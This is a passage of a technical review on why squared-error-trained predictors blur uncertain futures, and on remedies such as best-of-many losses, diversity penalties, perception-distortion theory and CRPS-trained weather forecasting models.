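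Accuracy on BAIR depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues compared activations of VGG, the classification network, and found the VAE-only version best, SAVP slightly worse and the GAN-only version much worse. A model whose predictions vary little is unlikely to produce the recorded future even in 100 attempts. SV2P, the earlier VAE of Babaeizadeh and colleagues, scored highest on PSNR, although its frames were blurry and unrealistic.

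In another test, the models also received the commands sent to the robot, which remove most of the uncertainty about the arm. SAVP was then much less accurate than the VAE-only version on all three measures. Lee and colleagues suspect that SAVP underused the commands and so produced more variety than the situation allowed.

In this test, a VAE trained on absolute error had a higher PSNR than the same model trained on squared error, even though PSNR is computed from squared error. Lee and colleagues think that absolute error may separate the possible futures better, and they saw signs of this in preliminary tests on the moving shapes of Babaeizadeh and colleagues. That explanation would fit the earlier calculation for two futures, in which squared error makes the decoder change gradually from one future to the other, while absolute error makes it switch suddenly.

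### Training on the best of many samples

A pixel loss can also leave variety unpunished if it applies only to the best of several attempts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{k=1,\dots,N} \|y - G(x,z_k)\|^2\Big].$$

*Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks* (2017) used an early version of this idea to predict how objects move. If one sample comes close to the recorded future, the others can show different futures without increasing the loss. This method doesn't need an encoder or a discriminator, but it has to generate $N$ samples for every training example.

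Some networks produce a fixed number of outputs instead of random samples, in which case the loss is called winner-takes-all. *Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting* (2024) explains that training with squared error amounts to clustering the possible futures. Each output moves to the mean of the futures closest to it. Two outputs are enough for a strip with two places. With three equally likely places, the best solution is for one output to draw a single place and the other to draw a superposition of the remaining two. This pair has an expected error of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for two sharp outputs. The superposition therefore returns whenever there are more futures than outputs.

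In *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) use this loss to train a network to predict several samples of the future, then group the samples into modes. They chose this over predicting the modes directly as a mixture of simple distributions because networks that do that are unstable in training and prone to mode collapse.

With random draws, the samples on the strip are also less sharp than one might expect. Take two equally likely places, and let each sample have brightness $c$ at A and $1-c$ at B. If $F(c)$ is the share of samples with a brightness of at most $c$ at A, the expected loss is

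$$2\int_0^1 \Big[(1-c)\,F(c)^N + c\,\big(1-F(c)\big)^N\Big]\,dc.$$

For $N \ge 2$, this is lowest when

$$\frac{F(c)}{1-F(c)} = \Big(\frac{c}{1-c}\Big)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

With two samples, this gives $F(c) = c$, so every brightness from black to white is equally likely. Under the earlier definition, a frame is mixed if its weaker future has more than 10% of the weight, so 80% of the samples are mixed. The share falls to 12% with ten samples and 6% with twenty. Mixed frames remain because they limit the error when all the samples would otherwise land in the wrong place.

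An adversarial loss can discourage these frames, and Social GAN, which predicts the paths of pedestrians, trains on both. But the best-of-many loss also distorts the probabilities. Suppose every sample is sharp and place A has probability $p$. The loss is lowest when the generator draws A with odds of

$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

If the true probabilities of two futures are 90% and 10%, using two samples preserves them. Using three changes them to 75% and 25%, and using twenty changes them to 53% and 47%. Once the likely future is almost certain to appear among the samples, drawing it more often barely reduces the loss, while missing the rare one still produces a large loss.

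Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove a similar result for futures that vary continuously. With many samples, the generator learns approximately the square root of the true density, scaled to integrate to one. If the future is a single number with true density $p$, and the generator has density $g$, the nearest of $N$ samples is typically $1/(2Ng)$ away, so the expected distance is proportional to $\int p/g$. The density that minimises this is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$.

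They checked this by drawing 256 samples at a time from powers of a normal distribution and measuring how close the nearest one came to a draw from the original distribution. The nearest sample came closest when the power was 0.5, the square root. On recorded paths of cars and pedestrians, correcting the learned density by raising it to a power made the true paths more likely under the model.

The square root may overstate the problem for video. In $n$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest sample shrinks only as $(Ng)^{-1/n}$, and the same calculation gives a density proportional to $p^{\,n/(n+1)}$. The exponent is 1/2 in one dimension and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Thiede and Brahma, however, state the square root for any number of dimensions. The distortion between a few separate futures doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because on the strip it depends only on the probabilities and $N$.

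Thiede and Brahma also object to using the best of many samples as a test score, because it rewards a model for spreading its predictions too widely. The comparison is especially unfair if only one of the models was trained on that score. They recommend also reporting how likely the recorded future is under the model. Lee and colleagues' accuracy scores have the same weakness because they use the closest of 100 samples, though SAVP was not trained on those scores.

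If the training data contained several true futures for each past, the loss could train every sample instead of just the best one. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) generates such data artificially for moving vehicles and pedestrians and compares each prediction with the set of possible paths. This gave significantly lower error than training only the best sample. Recorded video, however, shows only one future for each past.

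### Rewarding differences between samples

The most direct remedy is to reward the generator whenever two random codes produce different outputs. Yang and colleagues draw two codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, for the same past, generate the outputs $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ from them, and calculate the ratio

$$r = \frac{\|\hat y_1-\hat y_2\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}.$$

They cap $r$ at a fixed limit, average it over many pairs of codes, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the generator's loss. This term is zero if the generator ignores the noise. The cap keeps the reward bounded. Dividing by the distance between the codes means that even similar codes have to lead to different outputs. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues show, a training step that moves the output for one code towards a common outcome can pull the outputs for many other codes towards it too.

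The method needs no encoder, so it avoids the mismatch between encoded and random codes. Yang and colleagues compared it with BicycleGAN on turning labels of building fronts into photographs. When they increased the code from 8 numbers to 256, FID (lower is better) rose from 63.0 to 111.5 for BicycleGAN, but only from 57.2 to 60.8 for their method.

But the weight needs careful tuning. On the same task, a generator without the penalty had an FID of 85.1 and a diversity of 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 8, FID improved to 57.2 and diversity rose to 0.18. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 increased diversity only slightly, to 0.20, and worsened FID to 191.

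The strip shows why more variety isn't always better. If we ignore the distance between codes, two independent samples that each draw A with probability $g$ differ by an average of $4g(1-g)$ in absolute error. If the true probability of A is 90%, a perfect sampler scores 0.36, while one that draws both places equally often scores 1. The penalty therefore favours rare futures too strongly, as the best-of-many loss does. It also rewards variety when only one future is possible, because it doesn't depend on the data.

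The kind of variety depends on how the difference between samples is measured. When Yang and colleagues filled in the missing centre of a face and rewarded pixel differences between samples, the samples mostly differed in overall skin colour. When they measured the differences on the discriminator's layers instead, the samples showed different expressions and identities. FID was almost the same in both cases.

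For video, they added their penalty to the GAN part of SAVP and compared the result with the full SAVP model. They generated 100 samples for each test video. They measured diversity and distance on pixels, in thousandths, and similarity on VGG activations. The last two columns use the best sample on each measure.

| Data | Model | Diversity | Similarity to the recorded future | Distance from the recorded future |
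|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIR | GAN | 2.48 | 0.862 | 22.46 |
| BAIR | SAVP | 18.93 | 0.870 | 20.44 |
| BAIR | GAN with diversity penalty | 26.75 | 0.874 | 18.46 |
| KTH | GAN | 0.04 | 0.803 | 5.00 |
| KTH | SAVP | 0.51 | 0.778 | 5.48 |
| KTH | GAN with diversity penalty | 3.96 | 0.855 | 3.84 |

The penalty gave the best result in every column, with a simpler model than SAVP. The difference was largest on KTH, where SAVP's samples hardly varied. Diversity is a biased test because the penalty trains the generator to increase almost exactly that quantity. The gains in similarity and distance are better evidence that some of the added variety is useful, though a wider spread of samples also makes a close match more likely. None of these measures shows whether a typical sample looks real.

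## What sharpness costs in accuracy

When a white pixel is equally likely to appear at either of two places on the strip, every predictor that draws only real futures has exactly twice the squared error of the superposition. Blau and Michaeli proved that accuracy and realism also conflict for other measures of error. They studied image restoration, where the input is a damaged photograph instead of past frames, but their proof applies to any input that leaves several outcomes possible.

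### The perception-distortion theorem

The theorem relates a predictor's distortion to its perceptual quality. Distortion is the average error between a prediction and the recorded frame, on any measure that is zero for a perfect match. Perceptual quality is how closely the predictions as a group resemble real frames, whether or not each matches its own recorded frame. Blau and Michaeli express it as a distance $d$ between the distributions of real and predicted frames, so zero is best.

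One such distance, total variation $d$, measures how well a judge can tell real frames from generated ones. If the judge knows both distributions and sees one frame that is equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible success rate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d$. On the strip with two equally likely places, this is 100% for the superposition, 75% for a predictor that always draws the pixel at A, and 50% for one that picks a place at random.

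The best perceptual quality available at a given distortion $D$ is

$$P(D) = \min_{p(\hat y \mid x)} d(p_y, p_{\hat y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(y,\hat y)] \le D,$$

where $\Delta$ is the measure of error. The theorem states that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ increases, and that the curve is convex for most common distances $d$.

The first part holds because a looser limit on distortion still allows every predictor that met the stricter one. For the second part, take the best predictors at two distortion levels and choose between them for each input with a biased coin. The mixture's distortion is the weighted average of the two levels. Its outputs follow the weighted mixture of the two output distributions, so if $d$ is convex, their distance from the real frames is at most the weighted average of the two distances. The best predictor at that distortion is at least as close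 to the real frames as the mixture, so the curve cannot rise above the straight line between the two points.

On the strip, with squared error and total variation, such coin tosses produce every point on the curve. A predictor that shows the superposition half the time and a random real future the other half has an error of 0.75, and the best judge catches it 75% of the time. A predictor that always draws A is just as easy to catch but has an error of 1, so it lies well off the curve.

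Accuracy and realism conflict unless the most accurate predictor is also perfectly realistic. With absolute error and equal odds, picking a place at random is realistic and as accurate as the superposition, but it is no longer the most accurate choice once one place is likelier. Blau and Michaeli prove that such ties and this sensitivity to small changes are general limits. If several predictors tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong output distribution. If there is only one best predictor, some arbitrarily small change to the problem makes its outputs unrealistic. The proof also covers losses on network layers, although in their tests the trade-off was milder for measures that capture the content of an image.

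Those tests compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six measures of distortion. No algorithm had both the best realism and the lowest distortion on any measure. The most realistic ones had a root-mean-square error nearly $\sqrt2$ times the lowest, which is about the ratio expected from random sampling.

An algorithm far from the curve can still improve in both respects. This may be why the adversarial loss raised PSNR in Mathieu and colleagues' experiments but not in Sülün's.

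### Tracing the curve with the adversarial weight

If a generator minimises distortion plus $\lambda$ times an adversarial loss that measures a distance between distributions, each value of $\lambda$ selects a point on the curve. To test this, Blau and Michaeli added blank images to a set of handwritten digits so that one image in eleven was blank. They then added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation three times the difference between black and white.

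They trained a Wasserstein GAN to remove the noise, using squared error and several values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3. As $\lambda$ increased, the digits went from blurry but accurate to sharp but inaccurate. The measured points formed a steadily falling curve that started, with $\lambda$ near zero, very close to the theoretical optimum for squared error.

The experiment also included a method that always chooses the most probable image. The blank image had a prior probability of 1 in 11, and each digit image had 1 in 59,400, so the method returned more blanks as the noise increased. Its outputs were sharp but unrealistic as a group, much like the black strip that minimises absolute error when three places are equally likely. One of the GANs had the same squared error, but its outputs were far more realistic.

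The realism scores are less certain than the squared errors. Blau and Michaeli took them from the critic's final loss, treating it as an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance up to a constant factor. Stanczuk and colleagues later found that such critics can approximate this distance poorly. The change from blurry to sharp digits is visible without the critic, but the exact shape of the curve depends on the critic's scores.

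### The exact curve for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found a formula for the curve when distortion is squared error and realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance. This version of the Wasserstein distance uses the root-mean-square distance that the frames have to move instead of the average. The lowest possible distortion at a distance of $P$ is

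$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\big)^2.$$

$D^*$ is the squared error of the conditional mean, the lowest that any predictor can reach. $P^*$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of these means and that of real frames. If a distance of $P^*$ or more is acceptable, a predictor can reach $D^*$. Reducing the distance below $P^*$ adds error that grows with the square of the reduction, so halving it from $P^*$ adds a quarter as much error as reducing it to zero.

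The best predictors along the curve are weighted averages of the two extremes:

$$\hat y_P = \Big(1 - \frac{P}{P^*}\Big)\hat y_0 + \frac{P}{P^*}\,\mu(x),$$

where $\hat y_0$ is the most accurate of the perfectly realistic predictors. On the strip with equal odds, $D^*$ is 0.5 and $P^*$ is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.707, so perfect realism costs $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Halfway along, the predictor picks a place at random and draws it at 75% brightness, with a 25% ghost at the other place. Its error is 0.625. By the Wasserstein-2 distance, this frame is halfway to perfect realism, yet a judge who knows the real frames would reject it every time. The price of realism therefore depends on how one measures it.

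Random sampling is the fully realistic method that loses the least accuracy in this example, but not in general. Suppose the past contains a weak cue. In half of the clips, the cue gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and in the other half these probabilities are reversed.

| Predictor | Squared error | Best judge who sees only the prediction | Best judge who also sees the past |
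|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the futures | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Always the likelier place | 0.8 | 50% | 70% |
| Place drawn from the true probabilities | 0.96 | 50% | 50% |

Always drawing the likelier place produces A in half the clips and B in the other half, as in the real data. No realistic predictor can have a lower error, since $(P^*)^2$ is 0.32 here and the formula gives $D(0) = 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8$.

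But for any single past, this predictor never shows the less likely future. The curve, like FID and similar scores, measures realism over all the outputs together, so it does not penalise this omission. If the outputs also have to be realistic for each past separately, the predictor must sample futures according to their true probabilities, and its error is then exactly twice the minimum.

Freirich and colleagues show that random sampling has the lowest error of any method whose outputs have the right distribution when the input reveals some components of the image perfectly and others not at all. They expect this to be rare in practice. Suppose instead that the unknown is a number from a standard Gaussian, and the input is that number plus equally strong noise. The conditional mean is half the input and has an error of 0.5, while a random sample has an error of 1. Multiplying the input by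 0.71 gives numbers with the right distribution and an error of 0.59, without any random sampling.

### Choosing a point after training

According to this theory, a user who has one accurate model and one realistic model can get intermediate tradeoffs between accuracy and realism by averaging their outputs with different weights. Several recent methods can produce these tradeoffs with only one model.

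Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, use a diffusion model, which normally adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step. They multiply the variance of this noise by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0, the output approaches the conditional mean, and at 1 it is a random sample. If the possible images for a given input follow a Gaussian, the squared error is $(1+\lambda)$ times the minimum, which they prove is optimal. The proof does not cover a ball that may fall either way, because a Gaussian has only one peak.

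In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first search for the most probable image, which they use in place of the mean because it takes less computation to find. They then add noise to this image and use a diffusion model to remove the noise by sampling. The more noise they add, the closer the result comes to an ordinary random sample. On face photographs, their method gave better combinations of accuracy and realism than Wang and colleagues' method on all four tasks tested.

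However, the most probable image is close to the mean only when there is one main possibility. On the strip with two equal places, it is one of the two real futures and has twice the error of the mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that complex multimodal cases need further study. Adding noise can also worsen both accuracy and realism. When they filled in randomly missing pixels in everyday photographs, adding noise lowered PSNR from 28.1 to 27.2 decibels and raised FID from 61 to 92. They suggest that the inputs in this test left little uncertainty, so accuracy and realism mostly went together.

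In *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra use a network that can jump directly from one noise level to another. The network averages its direction of travel over a stretch of the path from noise to image, and a setting called the lookahead determines the length of that stretch. The output is the conditional mean when there is no lookahead, but the outputs follow the distribution of real images when the lookahead is full. In a two-dimensional test with two possible answers, increasing the lookahead moved the reconstructions from the empty space between the answers to the answers themselves.

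They prove that this is optimal for Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction. On animal photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, full lookahead improved FID from 13.5 to 9.1 but lowered PSNR by 1.8 decibels. The setting worked less reliably when a whole square of the image was missing. Filling in a missing square is arguably the task closest to predicting an uncertain future, because very different contents may fit the surrounding pixels.

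### False details in sharp predictions

If a white pixel will appear at A with probability 0.6 or at B with probability 0.4, the mean frame shows a gray pixel at each location, with brightness equal to its probability. This frame matches neither possible future, but it shows where the outcome is uncertain. A sharp frame with one white pixel at A is wrong 40% of the time, and nothing in it indicates this uncertainty. Blur is an imperfect sign of uncertainty, because a network that is too small or poorly trained can also produce it.

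In image restoration, researchers call plausible but false content a hallucination. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, relate it to realism through entropy power, a measure of how widely a random quantity spreads. If $h$ is the entropy of a quantity with $n$ dimensions, its entropy power is

$$N = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h/n}.$$

If a model's outputs are perfectly realistic for each input, the entropy power of its error is provably at least twice that of the unknown image. The error combines two independent uncertainties, one about the true image and one about which image the model will draw. In tests of enlarging photographs and filling in missing parts, no model had both low uncertainty and high realism.

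Cohen and colleagues use this uncertainty to measure hallucination, rather than counting false details. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they had to replace it with a Gaussian upper bound. When there are a few distinct futures, entropy power depends on how much variation surrounds each one and hardly at all on how far apart they are. If the ball's two paths are each known exactly, entropy power is zero, and the theorem does not capture the risk that a prediction shows the ball on the wrong side.

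In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study individual false details instead. Suppose two real images differ by one detail that barely affects the input. A model that restores the first image perfectly will tend to add the same detail to the second. On the strip with equal odds, a deterministic predictor that is exactly right when the pixel appears at A must also draw it at A when it appears at B. A better network cannot fix this, because the information needed to tell the two cases apart is missing from the input. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, for models whose outputs are realistic and fit the input, the size of such false details is limited by how much the images that fit the same input can differ.

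In a study of brain scans that software reconstructed from faster, less complete measurements, 94.5% of the scan sequences were rated good or fair for image quality, yet 84.8% contained new artefacts. Some of these could have been mistaken for signs of disease, although other scans of the same patients showed no lesions. Such details are often too small to change the squared error or SSIM much. *HalluGen* (2025) reports high disagreement among annotators, so expert labels are an uncertain guide too.

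### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Many adversarial predictors have no random input, or ignore the one they have. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that such a predictor can be realistic for its inputs only if it reacts strongly to tiny changes in them. They measure this sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between real pairs of input and outcome and the pairs that the predictor produces. Then

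$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are constants that depend on the problem. As $W$ approaches zero, $K$ must grow without limit.

A deterministic predictor can imitate chance only by using irrelevant details of its input. To show the ball falling left in half of nearly identical clips and right in the other half, it has to base its prediction on something like camera grain. The more finely it divides the possible grain patterns between the two outcomes, the more closely its outputs resemble random sampling, and the smaller the change in grain that flips the prediction. A predictor that always predicts the likelier future can avoid this, but then its pairs of input and outcome are not distributed like the real ones.

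Ohayon and colleagues changed each pixel of the input photographs by at most one grey level out of 255 and measured how much the outputs of image-enlarging networks changed. Among the networks closest to the trade-off, the outputs of the more realistic ones changed more. In another test, they altered 1,000 small, noisy pictures of faces, barely visibly, to try to make a classifier label the enlarged faces female. With a realistic adversarial network, the share that a second classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. With a network trained on absolute error alone, it fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%.

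Ohayon and colleagues used this sensitivity to obtain several plausible faces from a network with no random input, by searching for tiny input changes that produce very different outputs. Unlike random samples, these faces do not show how likely each possibility is.

### Matching the measure to the use

*Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (Sharifullin, Jiang and Chew, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its models predict the view from a car's front camera up to eight seconds ahead, given one frame and the driver's steering and acceleration. The table compares a regression model, a diffusion model and an equal average of the two. Similarity compares each prediction with the recorded frame in compressed form. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares collections of frames, as FID does, but works better on small test sets.

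| Model | Similarity (higher is better) | KID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.471 | 0.375 |
| Average of the two | 0.316 | 0.084 |
| Diffusion, corrected | 0.260 | 0.078 |
| Diffusion, uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.294 |

The blurry regression model scores better on similarity, and the diffusion model scores better on KID. Most of the diffusion model's advantage on KID depends on a correction to the mean and scale of its output, which Sharifullin and colleagues estimate from the training data. Neither score measures motion or how the predicted view responds to steering. The diffusion model reproduced 98% of the real fine frame-to-frame change but only 44% of the broad movement of the scene, less than the regression model's 56%. But its predicted view shifted with the steering (a rank correlation of 0.81), while the regression model's did not (−0.18). A planner needs that response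 to compare steering commands.

If the next processing step needs only an expected value, a blurred frame is the right output, and squared error and PSNR are the right measures. Sülün's video compression is one example. Blau and Michaeli say accuracy should also come first in medical imaging, but an image with a low average error can still contain a small false lesion.

If the aim is one plausible video for people to watch, real-or-fake tests and FVD work better. PSNR can mislead here, as on the BAIR robot videos, where it ranked SV2P's blurry predictions above SAVP's more realistic ones. The judges should also see the past frames, or they cannot detect a model that leaves out the less likely futures. Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting a measure of realism alongside one of distortion, since a model can score well on realism while ignoring its input.

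Planning requires a set of samples in which each outcome appears as often as it should. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an obstacle on a robot's shortest route, and hitting it carries a penalty of 100. In the most likely future, the route is clear and the penalty is zero, but the average penalty over a good set of samples is 10. A model that puts the obstacle in half of its samples would give an average of 50 and send the robot on needless detours. Scoring only the best of 100 samples would hardly distinguish this model from an accurate one. Telling them apart requires checking, over many clips, whether obstacles that appear in 10% of the samples occur in about 10% of the real futures.

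## Weather, movement and speech forecasts

The algebra that explains blurred video applies to any list of numbers, such as wind speeds on a map, a pedestrian's coordinates or the strength of each frequency in a voice.

### Weather maps that fade with time

In 2023, several neural networks equalled or beat the leading physics-based weather model at forecasting up to ten days ahead. One of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, takes two recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Each prediction contains about 86 million values for variables such as temperature, wind and humidity around the globe. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own predictions as input. It was trained to minimize squared error, and its forecasts become smoother the further ahead they extend.

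Meteorologists call this problem the double penalty. If a forecast shows a storm of the right strength in the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm is missing and once where the forecast put it. On the strip, a misplaced white pixel has an error of 2, while a black strip, with no storm, has an error of 1. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to weaken any storm whose position it can't predict. In a physics-based model, storms develop from the equations, so the double penalty only makes the model harder to score.

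Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated by how much. Take one pattern in the weather, scaled so that its true value $Y$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the forecast $X$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho.$$

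The error is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$, so a pattern that the network can predict with a correlation of 0.9 should appear at 90% of its natural strength, and one with a correlation of 0.3 at 30%. When the correlation is zero, a full-strength forecast has an error of 2 and a flat map has an error of 1, as on the strip.

The squared error of a global map is the sum of the errors for patterns of every size, so the same rule applies to each size separately. All patterns become harder to predict further ahead, but small ones are harder to predict than large ones, so fine detail fades first. Subich and colleagues tracked this effect during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast. For temperature patterns about 400 km long, strength and correlation stayed close. The network quickly learned to smooth these patterns, then restored part of their strength as it learned to predict them.

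The formula also suggests a remedy. Write $a_k$ and $b_k$ for the strength of the predicted and true patterns of size $k$, and $\rho_k$ for their correlation. The squared error is then

$$\sum_k \Big[(a_k-b_k)^2 + 2\,a_k b_k\,(1-\rho_k)\Big].$$

The second term penalises poor correlation, but the network can also reduce it by making $a_k$ smaller. Subich and colleagues replaced $a_k b_k$ with the larger of $a_k^2$ and $b_k^2$, so weakening a pattern below its true strength no longer reduces the second term. The loss is therefore lowest when the pattern has its true strength, even if the correlation is poor.

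Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further with this loss, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor. In five-day forecasts, the original had lost a quarter of the energy in patterns 1,250 km long. The new version kept nearly all of that energy, and they put its effective resolution at 160 km. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 1,250 km, because it marks the size below which the forecasts contain too much variation instead of too little.

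In forecasts from the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and more so the further ahead it forecast. The new version made them about as strong as in the reference data, but its position errors were unchanged. It still produces a single forecast, so when it puts a sharp storm in the wrong place, nothing in the forecast now shows that the position is uncertain.

### Rain forecasts trained with discriminators

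Forecasting rain an hour or two ahead from radar is even closer to video prediction. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) trained an adversarial model called DGMR on British radar maps in which each cell covers one square kilometre. DGMR takes a random input and four maps from the past 20 minutes, and generates 18 maps for the next 90 minutes. For comparison, they trained a standard network on absolute error, with extra weight on heavy rain. That network's forecasts for 90 minutes ahead had an effective resolution of 32 km.

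DGMR's generator trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat y) + T(x,\hat y)\big] - 20\,\Big\| w \odot \Big(\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6} \hat y_k - y\Big)\Big\|_1,$$

where the last term is averaged over all cells and times. Its parts do different jobs:

- The spatial discriminator $D$ judges individual maps, which discourages blur.
- The temporal discriminator $T$ judges whole sequences, including the past maps, which discourages sudden jumps.
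- The last term compares the real maps with the average of six generated forecasts. The weights $w$ make errors count more where heavier rain fell.

With the two discriminators alone, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that the rain would stay where it was. The last term made them more accurate about location. It is the same approach as Lee, Ha and Kim's, except that it uses absolute error. In theory, where rain is possible but unlikely in a cell, the expected absolute error is lowest if the model forecasts no rain there. The extra weight on heavy rain helps counteract this.

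Ravuri and colleagues then asked 56 meteorologists from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, to rank forecasts by accuracy and value. The meteorologists compared DGMR with PySTEPS, a widely used method that moves the existing rain along with the estimated wind, and with a network that predicts a separate probability distribution for each cell. Each judged 20 different events, seeing the real radar maps but not the names of the methods. They ranked DGMR first in 89% of cases with medium rain and 90% of cases with heavy rain.

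In later interviews, the meteorologists said they weighed location, extent, movement and intensity, so realistic texture alone does not explain their preference. Some also noted that DGMR's heavy rain faded by 90 minutes and that it predicted isolated showers poorly. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the rival network because its maps showed the most likely value in each cell, though Ravuri and colleagues had also tried drawing each cell's value at random, and the results were no better.

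### Weather ensembles without a discriminator

The most accurate global weather networks of the next few years produced several futures in other ways. Weather centres have long run ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found that a GraphCast ensemble made this way was consistently overconfident and beat ENS, the leading physics-based ensemble, on only 27% of targets. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ENS.

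GenCast is a diffusion model that generates a possible weather state for every 12 hours of the forecast. Price and colleagues compared its output with GraphCast's for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were sharp even 15 days ahead, but the average of 50 of them was blurry and looked much like GraphCast's single forecast. This is strong evidence that GraphCast's forecast is smooth mainly because it averages over possible futures, and that it lies close to the conditional mean.

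Averaging also distorts quantities that forecasters calculate from the map. If the wind will blow at 20 metres per second from either the east or the west, the two possibilities average to no wind. GraphCast's forecasts greatly underestimated wind speed, while GenCast's had almost no such bias. GenCast also scored better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

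The measure in these comparisons was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Other networks now train on it directly. For a single number, let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the number will be at most $z$. If the true value turns out to be $y$, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[y \le z]\big)^2\, dz,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y \le z]$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. At each threshold $z$, the score is the squared error of a probability. The mean of a yes-or-no event is its probability, so the best forecast is the true distribution. Squared error causes no blur here because it applies to the probabilities instead of the weather itself.

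The score has an equivalent form in terms of two independent samples from the forecast, $X$ and $X'$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The first term is ordinary absolute error, and the second rewards samples that differ. Suppose a pixel will be white with probability $p$, and a model draws it white with probability $g$. The expected score is

$$g(1-p) + (1-g)p - g(1-g) = (g-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

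which is lowest when $g = p$. Without the second term, the best choice would be to always draw the likelier colour. The absolute values matter too. If we squared both distances instead, the second term would equal the variance of the samples and exactly cancel its cost in the first. Every amount of spread would then have the same score.

The table compares squared error with the CRPS on the strip with two equally likely places, adding up both pixels.

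| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | **0.5** | 1 |
| White pixel always at A | 1 | 1 |
| Black strip | 1 | 1 |
| Place drawn at random | 1 | **0.5** |
| Separate coin toss for each place | 1 | **0.5** |

In practice, a network draws only a few samples per training example. With two samples, an unbiased estimate of the score is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y| - |x_1-x_2|\big).$$

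This error is zero if the truth lies between the two samples, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer sample. Spreading the samples apart makes them more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth, but increases the error when both land on the same side.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that in this unbiased version, if one of the two samples is exactly right, the other can be anywhere without penalty. The standard formula does not have this flaw, but with few samples it rewards spread too little. For example, with two samples, a model would get its best score on a pixel that is white 60% of the time by drawing it white 70% of the time. Lang and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of 95% unbiased and 5% standard loss.

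Lang and colleagues' model, AIFS-CRPS, has largely the same design as an earlier ECMWF network trained on squared error, so comparing the two is a good test of the loss. The earlier network's maps lost small-scale detail over ten days, while individual forecasts from AIFS-CRPS kept it. AIFS-CRPS also beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables, often by 5–20%, though it did worse high in the atmosphere. For some variables its forecasts varied too much. Lang and colleagues suspect this was caused by the starting conditions, which came from the physics-based system and included extra variation that the network probably didn't need.

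The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the CRPS. Like pixel error, it is calculated one location at a time, so separate coin tosses for each location score as well as real futures. In the rain study, the network that predicted each cell separately scored about as well as DGMR on single cells, but much worse on averages and maximums over larger areas.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem through the design of its network, FGN. FGN is also trained on the CRPS at each location, with two samples. But all the randomness in one forecast step comes from 32 random numbers that affect all 87 million outputs across the globe, so the network can't vary each location independently. Alet and colleagues suggest that the easiest way for it to get every location right is to learn how locations vary together,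 although nothing guarantees this.

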